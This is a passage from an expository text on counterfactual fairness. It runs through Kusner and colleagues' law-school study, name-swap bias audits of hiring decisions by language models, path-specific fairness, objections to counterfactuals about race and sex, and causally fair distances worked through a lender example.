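Kusner and colleagues tried this by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey recorded each student's race, sex, earlier grades, law school admission test score and average first-year grade. They believed that race and sex affect all the other features, so the first level left them without any inputs. For the second level, they assumed that a hidden trait, knowledge, affects both sets of grades and the test score. For the third, they predicted earlier grades and test scores from race and sex,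 subtracted the predictions from the actual values, and kept the remainders. They compared the results with those of two predictors that ignore the twin rule. Rosenblatt and Witter later repeated the experiment with their own code. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of the prediction errors.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error in Kusner and colleagues | Error in Rosenblatt and Witter |
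|---|---|---|---|
| Full | race, sex, grades, test score | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| Unaware | grades, test score | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| Second level | estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Third level | remainders of grades and test score | 0.918 | 0.908 |

In the original experiment, the twin rule raised the error by 5 to 6 percent compared with the full predictor. The increase was in a similar range in the repeat, but there the third-level predictor beat the unaware one, so the ranking in the middle of the table is not robust.

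Kusner and colleagues also generated artificial students and their twins from the second-level model. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions of both the full and the unaware predictor, though the unaware predictor's shifted less. Changing a student's sex made little difference, because sex had almost no effect on grades and test scores in the fitted model. The simulation shows how the predictors behave if that model is true. Kusner and colleagues call this normal practice in causal research, but it can't show that knowledge is a real trait, or that race affects grades as it does in the equations.

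### Flip tests in hiring

Auditors of deployed systems rarely have a causal model, so they usually test a version of the flip. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sorts an applicant's features into "merit" features and protected proxies, meaning the protected attributes and close stand-ins for them. The audit sets the proxies to the values of the privileged group, leaves the merit features alone and scores the applicant again. If the decision changes, a human should review it.

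Barach tried the audit on American census records, counting an income above $50,000 as a successful application. Sex, race and being over forty were the proxies, and education, weekly hours and type of employer were the merit features. The audit changed 8 percent of decisions, and it would have moved 0.9 percent of all applicants from rejected to accepted. Before any correction, women's success rate was 8 percent of men's. Reversing every flagged decision raised that figure to 45 percent, far below the 80 percent that American regulators use as a rule of thumb.

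Barach attributes the remaining gap to the link between merit features and the protected attributes. Some women might have worked longer hours or studied for longer if they had been men, but the audit leaves their hours and education unchanged. The audit would not flag the lender's treatment of Clara, because education and income count as merit. Barach acknowledges that the method measures how the scoring system uses its inputs, not causes in the world.

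The reported numbers also don't fit the description well. In Barach's worked example, being female, being non-white and being over forty each lower the score, so moving people to the privileged values should never lower anyone's score. Yet men's scores fell by 7.5 points on average, and most of the changed decisions went from acceptance to rejection. A baseline at the population average would explain these results better.

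Tests of language models usually change only the name on a résumé. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models had to decide whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, offered interviews to candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The newer models showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names, up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

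A model can treat many pairs unequally and still have an average gap near zero. GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of only 0.14 points, but it answered differently for 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 percent. The White name got the better answer in 871 of them and the Black name in 904, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Kusner and colleagues rejected a rule about averages because of this kind of cancelling. GPT-3.5-turbo, despite its clear bias, answered differently for only 5.8 percent of pairs. Some of these differences may have little to do with race, since a model could react to any change of name. Pairs with two different White names would help separate the two effects, but the experiment had none.

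Results also depend on how the auditor asks. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage before collecting data, and none showed a significant effect of the name after correction for multiple testing. The choice between having the models rate candidates and having them rank candidates mattered about as much as the demographic differences did.

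Swapping the name on a résumé leaves the schools and jobs unchanged, so it tests how a recruiter or language model responds to a signal of race or gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which also varies only the names on résumés, uses its race and gender labels as shorthand for such signals, not as facts about people. The test is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the candidate would have had a better résumé as a member of another group.

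### Effects that may be legitimate

The twin rule forbids a decision from depending on any effect of the protected attribute, even though some of those effects may be acceptable grounds for it. The usual example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate than men, largely because they applied to more competitive courses. Suppose one course admits 60 percent of applicants and another admits 20 percent, whatever their gender. If three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, though neither course treats women worse.

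In Simpson's paradox, a pattern in the whole group reverses or disappears within subgroups. The twin rule doesn't avoid the problem, because a woman's counterfactual twin might have chosen the easier course. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in this example, if there are no hidden common causes, any admissions process that satisfies the rule must also admit men and women at equal rates overall.

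Kusner and colleagues therefore offer a path-specific version. Someone first decides which causal paths from the attribute to the decision are unfair. Let F be the features that lie on none of those paths, and f the applicant's actual values for them. The rule becomes

P(Ŷ_{A←a, F←f}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′, F←f}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The twin keeps the same values for F, and everything else changes as before. At Berkeley, F would be the choice of course.

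In the lender's case, suppose we accept the effect of gender on education but object to its direct effect on income. Clara's new twin has the same education as she does, 0, an income of 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and a total of −1. That is too low for a loan, so Clara no longer has a complaint. But Adam's new twin has education 1, income 0 and a total of 1. The lender refuses this twin but approved Adam, so it still breaks the path-specific rule, though for a different person.

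The result now depends on which paths count as unfair. Kusner and colleagues accept the Berkeley path if the choice of course was under the applicant's control. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from courses that were easier to get into would object to that path too. The mathematics can't settle this disagreement, but to use the path-specific version, both sides have to say which paths they consider unfair.

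Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses a related objection by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic about a law school applicant whose disability halves the hours available for study. If this applicant has the same grades as everyone else, they are probably exceptional, but a causal model might give them an average twin. Silva, one of the inventors of the twin rule, replies that if the disability never raises anyone's grades, a good model would give this applicant a twin with grades at least as good as their own. A predictor that uses a positively weighted sum of a person's grades with and without the disability then ranks the applicant at least as high as a non-disabled one with the same record.

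That answers the objection to the definition, but the practical danger remains. The model has to assume that the disability lowers grades, and that effect might not appear in data that cover only people who got as far as applying. Silva agrees that such selection is a serious problem.

Silva takes another objection more seriously. An applicant who has faced disadvantages may go on facing them, so a business owner who suffers from local prejudice really is more likely to default. A lender who follows the twin rule ignores that risk, and the borrower may end up in debt. Silva suggests that lenders could still use the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, and that public funds or tax incentives could cover part of the losses. This seems the right kind of answer, but the twin rule can still harm the people it protects if nobody pays for the extra risk.

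### Whether the same person could have had another race

A deeper objection is that counterfactuals about race or gender may not make sense. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider the claim that Nora would have got a mortgage if she had not been Latina. To judge it, we have to know what it would mean to change this one thing about Nora and nothing else. They argue that social categories usually don't allow such a change.

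They build on Kohler-Hausmann's argument that the counterfactual model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in law and social science. They also build on a later paper by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who suggest replacing causal diagrams with constitutive ones, which show what a category consists of instead of what it causes. The three-step calculation of a twin replaces the equation for race and keeps all the others, which assumes that race is separate from its effects. If Nora's being Latina consists partly of a family history, a language and the way other people treat her, then those are not effects of her ethnicity, and nothing separate is left to change.

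Kasirzadeh and Smart add that the counterfactual is vague. Philosophers often evaluate such claims by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours, but different ways of ranking worlds by similarity can give contradictory answers about Nora. A causal model avoids an explicit ranking by keeping the background variables fixed, but someone has to choose those variables, which is much like choosing a ranking.

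The choice of protected attributes affects what the twin rule allows. If a model protects an applicant's race but not the mother's, an intervention on the applicant's race leaves the mother's race unchanged, so the rule lets a lender use the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the modeller should then protect the mother's race too. Silva adds that the definition never required this, because deciding what to protect is a value judgement.

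The main objection is that race and sex can't be causes, a position Kusner and colleagues think is counterproductive. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, employers can randomise the names on applications, which changes the race that a recruiter perceives. Silva is more impatient and calls the argument a "zombie". The argument is that because race is complex, no meaningful aspect of it can be a cause, which doesn't follow.

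The reply works for single aspects such as perceived race. But changing only the perception leads to a name swap, and the twin rule was supposed to also account for the schooling and income the person would have had. For that, the modeller must say which changes count and from what age. The objection therefore shows that two competent modellers can disagree about who Nora's twin is without either making a mistake about the data, but it doesn't show that the twin rule is incoherent. Kasirzadeh and Smart similarly ask researchers to state such choices and value judgements openly.

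### The same refusal but unequal effort

Twins can get the same decision even when their scores are far apart. Suppose Erin, a woman with education 0 and income −3, applies to the original lender. She scores −3 and her twin, with education 1 and income 0, scores 1. The cutoff is 2, so the lender refuses both, and its decision about Erin satisfies the twin rule. But Erin is five points short of a loan, while her twin is one point short.

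Fang and colleagues measure effort as the size of the smallest change that would get a rejected applicant approved, and they calculate it in two ways. The first treats each feature as something the applicant changes separately, so Erin would need five more units of income and her twin one. The second accounts for the effect of one feature on others. In the lender's model, a unit of education also brings two units of income and therefore adds three points, so Erin needs 1.67 units of education and her twin 0.33, which is again a ratio of five to one.

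Their fairness criterion compares the average effort of rejected women with that of rejected men. Penalising the gap during training on mortgage data shrank it by more than 50 percent under the simple measure, with modest changes in predictive performance. Under the causal measure, the gap shrank by more than 90 percent, but expected loan losses rose. Equal averages could still hide pairs like Erin and her twin, just as equal approval rates can hide unequal treatment. The obvious extension is effort parity between twins, which would require the minimum effort needed for approval to be the same for both.

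Fang and colleagues warn that an effort gap between groups does not prove unfairness, since one group's rejected applicants may be further from approval for reasons relevant to repayment. This defence is weaker for a gap between twins, because their positions differ only as a result of the protected attribute. The lender would have to argue that the attribute's effect is itself legitimate.

Subtracting four points from men's scores would solve the problem in this example. Erin and her twin would both score −3 and need one more point to reach the new cutoff of −2. But if a pay rise is harder for a woman to get, Erin would still need more effort than her twin.

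### Is the twin rule only equal group rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the twin rule is basically the same as demographic parity, which requires decisions to have the same distribution in every protected group. If so, lenders could skip the causal model and equalise their approval rates.

One half of the argument is that the twin rule implies parity if the background variables have the same distribution in each group. Under the twin rule, setting everyone's gender to male or to female makes no difference to the distribution of decisions, so men and women must have equal approval rates. Silva accepts this for simple models but points out that it fails when a classifier uses something that varies between groups without being an effect of the attribute. Suppose the women who apply to a car insurer happen to be older than the men. Sex doesn't cause age, so a woman's twin is as old as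 she is. An insurer that sets prices by age alone therefore charges twins the same price, even though women and men pay different prices on average.

The other half of the claim, that parity leads to the twin rule, is wrong in the sense that matters. A lender could approve men with an above-average U_E and women with a below-average one. Half of each group would get a loan, so parity would hold, yet every person's twin would get the opposite decision. Comparing men and women with the same background values would reveal the violation. A 2026 result equates the twin rule with group parity at each level of latent ability.

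Rosenblatt and Witter reach their conclusion by taking any classifier that satisfies parity and defining its output as the background variable. In the example, "gets a loan" would become a trait that a person keeps when their gender changes, so the twin rule would hold by definition. They acknowledge that they are free to choose the causal model, and they cite earlier work showing that parity doesn't guarantee the twin rule once somebody else has fixed the model. Silva objects that there is no reason to think such a mathematical construct describes how the world produces people's records. Clara wants to know what would have happened to her as a man, and she can't learn that from a model invented to fit the lender's decisions.

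Silva also gives a subtler counterexample. Suppose a lender ranks applicants by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average, and approves everyone above 1.5. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, the approval rates are equal. A man at 2 gets the loan, but his twin's position depends on the correlation ρ between the scores people would have as men and as women. If ρ is 1, the twin is also at 2 and gets the loan. If ρ is 0.5, the twin's position is uncertain, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.87, and the chance of approval is about 28 percent. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody has a score both as a man and as a woman.

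In some models, parity does guarantee the twin rule. In the lender's model, gender adds a fixed amount to everyone's education and income, so any weighted sum of the three recorded features that has the same distribution for men and women also has the same value for both twins. Silva describes such cases as parity plus strong causal assumptions, and attributes the result mostly to the assumptions.

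Rosenblatt and Witter's repeat of the law-school experiment supports Silva more than they suggest. They tested whether predictions had the same distribution across four groups defined by race and sex. The second-level predictor passed and the third-level one clearly failed, although both were supposed to satisfy the twin rule. Silva attributes such failures to a wrong causal model, which makes a parity test a useful check on the model's assumptions. Rosenblatt and Witter also built two simple predictors that satisfy parity by adjusting each person's standing within their own group. Their errors were about 0.92, slightly lower than the second-level predictor's. But the second-level predictor ranked a set of 40 Black men very differently from the simple ones. Predictors that pass the same group test can therefore disagree widely about individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that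 the group test captures the twin rule.

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared twins and groups more directly. They used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs of celebrities. Human reviewers discarded bad edits, leaving 230 of 720 images. The classifiers predicted whether a person had blond hair. An ordinary classifier gave different answers for a photograph and its edited version in 10.26 percent of pairs. Training it to treat both versions alike reduced this to 2.53 percent, but the gap between the sexes rose from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points. That gap is the largest difference in how often the classifier gives a particular answer for men and women with the same true hair colour. This measure differs from demographic parity, so the result bears only indirectly on Rosenblatt and Witter's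 theorem.

Jung and colleagues trace the problem to hair length, which the editor left unchanged because they don't count it as an effect of sex, though the two are related. When they edited hair length separately, the ordinary classifier changed its answer for 15 percent of images and the twin-trained one for 20 percent, so the training seems to have made the classifier rely less on faces and more on hair. They then trained a classifier to match the average of the ordinary one's outputs for each photograph and its edited version. This brought the disagreement between twins to 4.44 percent and the group gap to 13.23 points, while accuracy fell from 95.5 to 93.1 percent.

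The finding depends on what counts as a twin. Jung and colleagues define sex by facial traits such as beards and jawlines, which don't affect hair length. But if the protected attribute is being a woman in a society where women tend to wear their hair long, the attribute does affect hair length. The edited photographs would then be closer to attribute flips, and a classifier that relied on hair length would break the twin rule as well as treat the groups unequally.

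## One rule for similar people and twins

A lender can settle Ben's complaint without settling Clara's. Suppose it replaces the cutoff with a ramp, so that the chance of approval is education plus income minus 1.5, kept between 0 and 1. Adam then has a 50 percent chance and Ben has 45 percent. The raw distance between two applicants is the difference in their education plus the difference in their income. Their chances never differ by more than this distance, so the ramp satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. But Clara has no chance of approval, while her twin, who would have Adam's record, has a 50 percent chance.

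The corrected cutoff, which takes four points off every man's score and approves everyone with at least −2, does the reverse. It treats twins alike, so Clara gets her loan, but it still refuses Ben while approving Adam, who is only 0.05 points ahead.

### Why adding the two conditions together fails

Imposing both conditions at once while keeping the raw distance is the obvious remedy, but it leaves almost no decision rules to choose from in the lender's model. The raw distance ignores gender, so a man and a woman with the same education and income are at distance zero and must have the same chance of a loan. The lender therefore can't use gender, yet it must still treat twins alike.

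Suppose the lender also never lowers anyone's chance of a loan for having more education or income. Clara, with education 0 and income −2, gets the same chance as her twin, who has 1 and 1. Since the lender ignores gender, a woman with education 1 and income 1 gets that chance too. So does her twin, a man with 2 and 4, then a woman with 2 and 4, and so on up. The same steps lead down from Clara's record to −1 and −5, then −2 and −8. All these records get the same chance. Every possible record has more education and income than one of them and less than another, so its chance can't be lower or higher than theirs. Everybody therefore has the same chance of a loan.

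Kusner and colleagues hinted at a solution in 2017. If a decision depends only on certain variables, one can treat two people as alike when they match on those variables, and choose the variables so that twins always match. This covers only exact matches, so people who nearly match require a distance that works the same way.

### A distance that is zero between twins

The 2025 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues uses the lender's model to show a flaw in the raw distance. The raw distance between Adam's record, (1, 1, 1), and his twin's, (0, 0, −2), is 4, even though the two have the same background values.

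The other problem is that raw distance can exaggerate small differences. If Adam's background value for education, U_E, were 0.05 higher, his education would be 1.05 and his income 1.1, because education also raises income. The raw distance from his actual record would be 0.15. With a similarity threshold of 0.1, this slightly different Adam would not count as similar to the actual Adam. In a model where gender, education and income don't affect each other, the same change would move him by only 0.05.

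The paper therefore defines a causal fair distance, which it calls a causally fair dissimilarity function or CFDF, by two properties.

1. The distance between a person and each of their twins is zero.
2. Small changes in the other background variables move a person only a small distance. However small a margin someone names, all sufficiently small changes stay within it.

We can build such a distance by describing people in the semi-latent space, which keeps the protected attribute as recorded and replaces every other feature with its background value. It is called semi-latent because only some of its coordinates are hidden. In the lender's model, the coordinates are G, U_E = E − G and U_I = I − G − 2E. A person and their twin differ only in G, so a distance that ignores G and adds up the differences in the other two coordinates has both properties.

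| Applicant | Record (G, E, I) | Semi-latent coordinates (G, U_E, U_I) | Raw distance from Adam | Causal distance from Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | (1, 1, 0.95) | (1, 0, −2.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clara | (0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, −2) | 4 | 0 |
| Dina | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

By raw distance, Dina is much closer to Adam than Clara is, but by causal distance, Clara is closer. Raising Adam's U_E by 0.05 moves him a causal distance of exactly 0.05. But the causal distance can also be larger than the raw distance. Two men with the same income and education of 1 and 1.05 are 0.05 apart in raw distance and 0.15 apart in causal distance, because the more educated man must have a U_I that is 0.1 lower to have the same income.

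Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe methods that transform records while keeping the distances between people nearly unchanged. Converting records to background values is instead meant to bring twins together, reducing the distance between Adam and Clara from 4 to 0.

In the lender's model nothing causes gender, so the semi-latent space is the same as the space of background variables. The two differ when a protected attribute has causes. Ehyaei and colleagues give a small example in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, where one feature is either 1 or −1 and the protected attribute is that feature multiplied by a background variable, which is 0 or 1. A person with the record (1, 1) has a twin with (1, −1). The model never produces the twin's record, since the background variable would have to be −1. A distance defined on background variables alone can't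 be applied to this twin, but the semi-latent space can represent it because it stores the attribute directly.

### Every such distance ignores the protected attribute

The lender's distance is one of many. In general, write x for a person's background values without the one for the protected attribute. For models in which each equation adds its background variable to the other terms, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that any distance of the form

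d(v, v′) = d_X(x, x′)

is a causal fair distance, provided that d_X shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x. They also prove the reverse. Every causal fair distance has this form if it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct route.

The proof of the reverse uses only the facts that twins are at distance zero and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose Clara has the record of Adam's twin, and Dina is any third person. The distance from Adam to Clara is zero, so going from Adam to Dina through Clara is as long as going from Clara to Dina. Adam is therefore no further from Dina than Clara is. Swapping Adam and Clara in this argument shows that Clara is no further from Dina than Adam is, so the two distances are equal. Replacing a person with their twin therefore never changes their distance from anyone,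 so distance can depend only on the background values.

The result fails without the triangle inequality. Suppose we double the distance whenever two people differ in gender. Twins are still at distance zero, and small changes in background values still have small effects, so both properties hold. But the distance now depends on gender, and it violates the triangle inequality because Adam is 6 from Dina, while the distances from Adam to Clara and from Clara to Dina add up to only 0 + 3 = 3.

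A causal fair distance is a pseudometric, meaning that two different points can be at distance zero, as Adam and Clara are despite their different records. Many theorems about robust optimisation assume an ordinary metric, which gives distance zero only to identical points, so Ehyaei and colleagues had to prove new versions. The zero distances also join men and women into a single space without gaps. By the halving argument, a yes-or-no rule on that space either gives everybody the same answer or has a jump somewhere, so the lender still needs a lottery.

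Many different distances satisfy the two properties. Even a distance of zero between all people satisfies both, and it would require the lender to treat everyone the same. *Bridging Causality* rules this out by requiring that only twins be at distance zero, but the 2025 definition doesn't. The raw distance fails only the first property. It exaggerates a change of 0.05 in U_E to 0.15, but that figure still shrinks to zero as the change does. The objection that 0.15 is too much is therefore about scale, which neither property determines.

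The lender could also use a different causal fair distance. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) defines equality between two people in a corrected world, called the FiND world, instead of the real one. The lender could do something similar by converting each woman's record into the one she would have as a man, then using the raw distance. Clara's record becomes education 1 and income 1, the same as Adam's. Dina's becomes education 2 and income 5, which puts her 5 from Adam instead of 3. This distance is causally fair because it depends only on background values, but it counts a change of 0.05 in U_E as 0.15.

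### CAPI fairness

In the 2023 paper that introduced CAPI fairness, Ehyaei and colleagues put a causal fair distance into the Lipschitz condition:

D(h(v), h(w)) ≤ d(v, w) for every pair of people v and w.

The constant L is 1 here. The inequality is the one Dwork and colleagues used, so only the distance is new.

The continuity rule implies the twin rule, because twins are at distance zero and so must have the same chance. It also implies robustness, meaning that a small change in someone's other background values can't change their chance by much.

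Neither the twin rule nor robustness is enough for CAPI fairness on its own. The 2023 paper gives an example in which the protected attribute affects nothing and the classifier approves everyone whose two other features add up to more than 5. Twins have identical features and get identical decisions, but people with totals just above and just below 5 get opposite ones. A classifier is robust but breaks the twin rule if it uses the original score and raises the chance of approval steadily from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 1 at 3.5. Small background changes then have small effects, but Adam has a 50 percent chance of approval and Clara has none.

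Together, though, the twin rule and robustness are enough to guarantee CAPI fairness, provided that we measure similarity by background values and that robustness means the same inequality for all pairs of the same gender. To compare a man with a woman, we can replace the man with his twin, who has the same chance as him and is at the same distance from the woman. We are then comparing two women, so the inequality already holds. CAPI fairness is therefore equivalent to the two conditions combined.

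A ramp on the corrected score can satisfy the whole rule. That score equals 3U_E + U_I, so a change of 0.05 in U_E changes it by 0.15, and the ramp must be at least three points long. The table compares one such ramp, where the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 at a score of −3.5 to 1 at −0.5, with the two rules that solve only half of the problem.

| Applicant | Ramp on education plus income | Cutoff on the corrected score | Ramp on the corrected score |
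|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 50% | approved | 50% |
| Ben | 45% | refused | 48% |
| Clara | 0% | approved | 50% |
| Dina | 100% | approved | 100% |

Ehyaei and colleagues note that one could use the epsilon-delta condition instead. That condition would guarantee only an approximate twin rule, because twins are always within delta of each other but their chances could still differ by up to epsilon.

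### What a neighbourhood looks like

The people within 0.05 of Adam form one small cluster around his record under an ordinary distance, but two clusters under the causal fair distance. The first consists of men with education between 0.95 and 1.05 and income between 0.90 and 1.10. The second consists of women with education between −0.05 and 0.05 and income between −2.10 and −1.90. Both are slanted parallelograms, because people in each with more education also tend to have more income.

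In general, a person's neighbourhood is the union of one such ball around the person and one around each twin. Twins therefore have the same neighbourhood, so Clara's is the same as Adam's. If we shrink the radius to zero, only Adam and his twin remain, provided the distance is zero only between twins. If the two genders were instead a distance of 1 apart, the cluster of women would disappear because they would all be too far away.

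Other categories don't create extra balls when the radius is smaller than the distance between their values. Suppose the lender also records home ownership and counts owners and renters as 0.1 apart. Everyone within 0.05 of Adam then has the same ownership status as he does. If the gap were only 0.03, the neighbourhood would also include balls around the versions of Adam and his twin with the other status. When distances combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, those extra balls have a radius of 0.04 instead of 0.05, because the change of status already accounts for part of the distance.

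### The unfair area

We can use the neighbourhood to measure how badly a yes-or-no classifier breaks the rule. Ehyaei and colleagues define the unfair area as the set of people who have somebody in their neighbourhood with a different decision. Its size is the share of the population that falls in it. The neighbour can be anyone the causal model allows, whether or not that person has ever applied.

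The original lender approves anyone whose total is at least 2. If s is the corrected score, 3U_E + U_I, then a man's total is s + 4 and a woman's is s. The lender therefore approves men when s is at least −2 and women when s is at least 2. When s is between −2 and 2, the decision depends on gender, so a person and their twin get opposite decisions. About 47 percent of people in the model are in this range.

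Neighbours within 0.05 can have a corrected score up to 0.15 higher or lower, so including them widens the range to between −2.15 and 2.15 and increases the unfair area to about 50 percent. In recorded features, the unfair area consists of men with totals from 1.85 to 6.15 and women with totals from −2.15 to 2.15. These bands run parallel to the classifier's decision boundary, the line where education and income add up to 2.

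The same reasoning applies to any linear classifier in a linear model with one two-valued protected attribute. The twin part of the band is as wide as the change in score caused by switching the attribute. With the lender's distance, the extra margin on each side is the radius times the largest change in score that a one-unit change in any other background variable can cause.

Adam, Clara and Ben are in the unfair area, and Dina is outside it. The lender refuses Ben's twin too, so Ben is in the area only because he is so close to Adam. Adam is in it even though he got his loan, because the measure counts everyone involved in an inconsistency, including those who benefit from it.

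Ehyaei and colleagues suggest removing the twin part by reversing some of the classifier's decisions afterward. The lender could approve every woman it refused whose twin it would have approved, which amounts to using the corrected cutoff. Refusing the men whose twins it would have refused would do equally well by this measure, but it would help nobody. Either way, a narrow band remains around the new cutoff. If the lender approves the women, the band covers corrected scores between −2.15 and −1.85, or about 3 percent of people.

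Twins also accounted for most of the unfair area in a test on real data. Ehyaei and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on American census records, with sex as the protected attribute, and found an unfair area of 21 percent at a radius of 0.05. Twins alone produced 18 percent, while small changes that kept sex the same produced 4 percent. These figures assume that the linear causal model the team fitted to the records is right. The paper also proposes a training method, CAPIFY, for reducing the unfair area.

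### Cancelling the effect of gender

The corrected score treats twins alike even though it uses education and income, both of which depend on gender. Substituting the model's equations shows why:

−4G + E + I = −4G + (G + U_E) + (3G + 2U_E + U_I) = 3U_E + U_I.

Being a man adds one point through education and three through income, and the first term subtracts all four. Without that term, the score is 4G + 3U_E + U_I, and twins' scores differ by four points.

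For a linear score aG + bE + cI, switching gender from 0 to 1 changes the score by a + b + 3c, so twins always have the same score when this sum is zero. Ehyaei and colleagues derive the general version of this condition in the 2023 paper, but then add that the classifier must rely only on "non-descendants" of the protected attribute, meaning variables the attribute doesn't affect. They repeat this in the published version. The added requirement doesn't follow from the condition. For example, a score with weights −4, 1 and 1 satisfies the condition but uses education and income, which are both descendants of gender.

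The remark is defensible if it refers to what remains after the cancellation, since U_E and U_I are not effects of gender. If it is advice about which recorded features to use, it would leave the lender with nothing useful. Kusner and colleagues were more careful. They proved that using only non-descendants of the attribute is enough for counterfactual fairness, and noted that a descendant is also allowed if the prediction's overall dependence on the attribute disappears, which they expected to be uncommon.

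A score can satisfy the condition without using gender. With a = 0, the weights on education and income must be in the ratio 3 to −1, which gives 3E − I = U_E − U_I. This score rises with education and falls with income. Ben scores 0.05 higher than Adam because he earns less, and Dina, the strongest applicant, comes last. If the lender approved everyone who scored at least 2, it would accept Adam, Ben and Clara and refuse Dina. The unfair area at a radius of 0.05 would be about 1 percent, smaller than for the corrected cutoff, so a small unfair area does not show that a classifier is sensible.

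### The objection that the corrected score uses gender

Many people would call the corrected cutoff plain discrimination, because it refuses Ben but approves a woman with exactly his education and income.

Kusner and colleagues accept that gender makes a difference in such a comparison but deny that this contradicts the twin rule. The woman's U_E and U_I are each one unit higher than Ben's, so the causal distance between her and Ben is 2, and the lender treats Ben and his own twin the same way. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it can persuade Ben only if he accepts the causal model. If being a man really added only three points, deducting four would put every man one point behind his twin.

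American law gives Ben's comparison more weight. The federal regulation on equal credit opportunity bars lenders from considering sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law provides otherwise. It allows some use of age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system doesn't count an older applicant's age against them, but it has no similar allowance for correcting a score by sex. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 specifically forbids employers to use either form of the lender's correction, adjusting the results of employment tests or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

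The ladder argument shows that, in the lender's model, a lender can't comply by using gender to design the classifier and then leaving it out of the final formula. However the rule is designed, it gives everyone the same chance if it ignores gender, treats twins alike and never penalises education or income.

In some models, a rule that ignores the attribute can still treat twins alike. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes one in which a single feature X equals the background value U for one group and 2U for the other. A classifier that approves everyone with a positive X ignores the attribute and always gives twins the same answer, because doubling a number doesn't change its sign. But this depends on the cutoff being zero. With a cutoff of 1, the classifier would refuse someone with U = 0.75 in the first group and approve their twin in the second.

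Even in that model, a rule that ignores the attribute can satisfy CAPI fairness only by giving everyone the same chance. It must treat twins alike, so it gives the same chance at X = 1, ½, ¼ and so on, since each value is the twin of the next. These values approach zero, and the rule can't jump there, so the chance at zero must also be the same. The same argument works from any starting value, positive or negative, so everyone has the same chance as a person at zero.

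The remaining option is to ignore gender and accept a gap between twins. In the lender's model, twins are four points apart, so a ramp on education plus income has to be 40 points long to keep the gap within 10 percentage points. If the ramp is centred on the old cutoff of 2, about 96 percent of applicants have a 31 to 69 percent chance of approval, so the lender would be choosing its borrowers largely at random.

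## Who decides which people are similar

The lender's causal distance gives one unit of U_E the same weight as one unit of U_I, but the causal model doesn't require equal weights. The model determines who is whose twin, but not how far apart everyone else is. Researchers have tried to get the missing distances from experts, panels of judges, auditors and training data.

### A formula from an expert or regulator

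Suppose a new applicant, Frank, has U_E = 2 and U_I = −2. Adam has U_E = 0 and U_I = −2, and Dina has U_E = 1 and U_I = 0. If both variables have equal weight, Frank is closer to Adam, at a distance of 2, than to Dina, at a distance of 3. But a unit of U_E adds three points to the corrected score and a unit of U_I adds only one, so an expert might reasonably give U_E three times the weight. Frank is then closer to Dina, at a distance of 5, than to Adam, at a distance of 6. With L = 0.1 and equal weights, Frank's chance of a loan can differ from Adam's by up to 20 percentage points and from Dina's by up to 30. With the expert's weights, the limits are 60 points for Adam and 50 for Dina.

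Several of the methods below assume a Mahalanobis distance, which also takes account of combinations of features:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ K (x − x′)).

K is a square table of weights. The entries on its diagonal apply to the squared difference in each feature, and the other entries apply to products of two differences. One choice of K for the lender's records gives

d² = (ΔE − ΔG)² + (ΔI − ΔG − 2ΔE)²,

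where Δ is the difference between two applicants. The brackets contain the differences in U_E and U_I, so twins are at distance zero. In a linear model, then, choosing K can settle both the causal question and the question of weights, and a mistake about either ends up in the same table.

Anyone can compute a published formula and dispute its weights. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) recall that Dwork and colleagues left the choice of formula to regulators or civil rights organisations. But Mukherjee and colleagues knew of no widely accepted formula for most tasks. Dwork and colleagues also suggested borrowing a similarity measure from a system for diagnosing heart patients. Fleisher doubts that such a measure would include the moral judgements that a fair measure needs.

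Räz argues that individual fairness is a very weak requirement under some distance formulas. For example, if a formula assigns distance 1 to every pair of different people, the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 permits every classifier.

### Asking people about pairs

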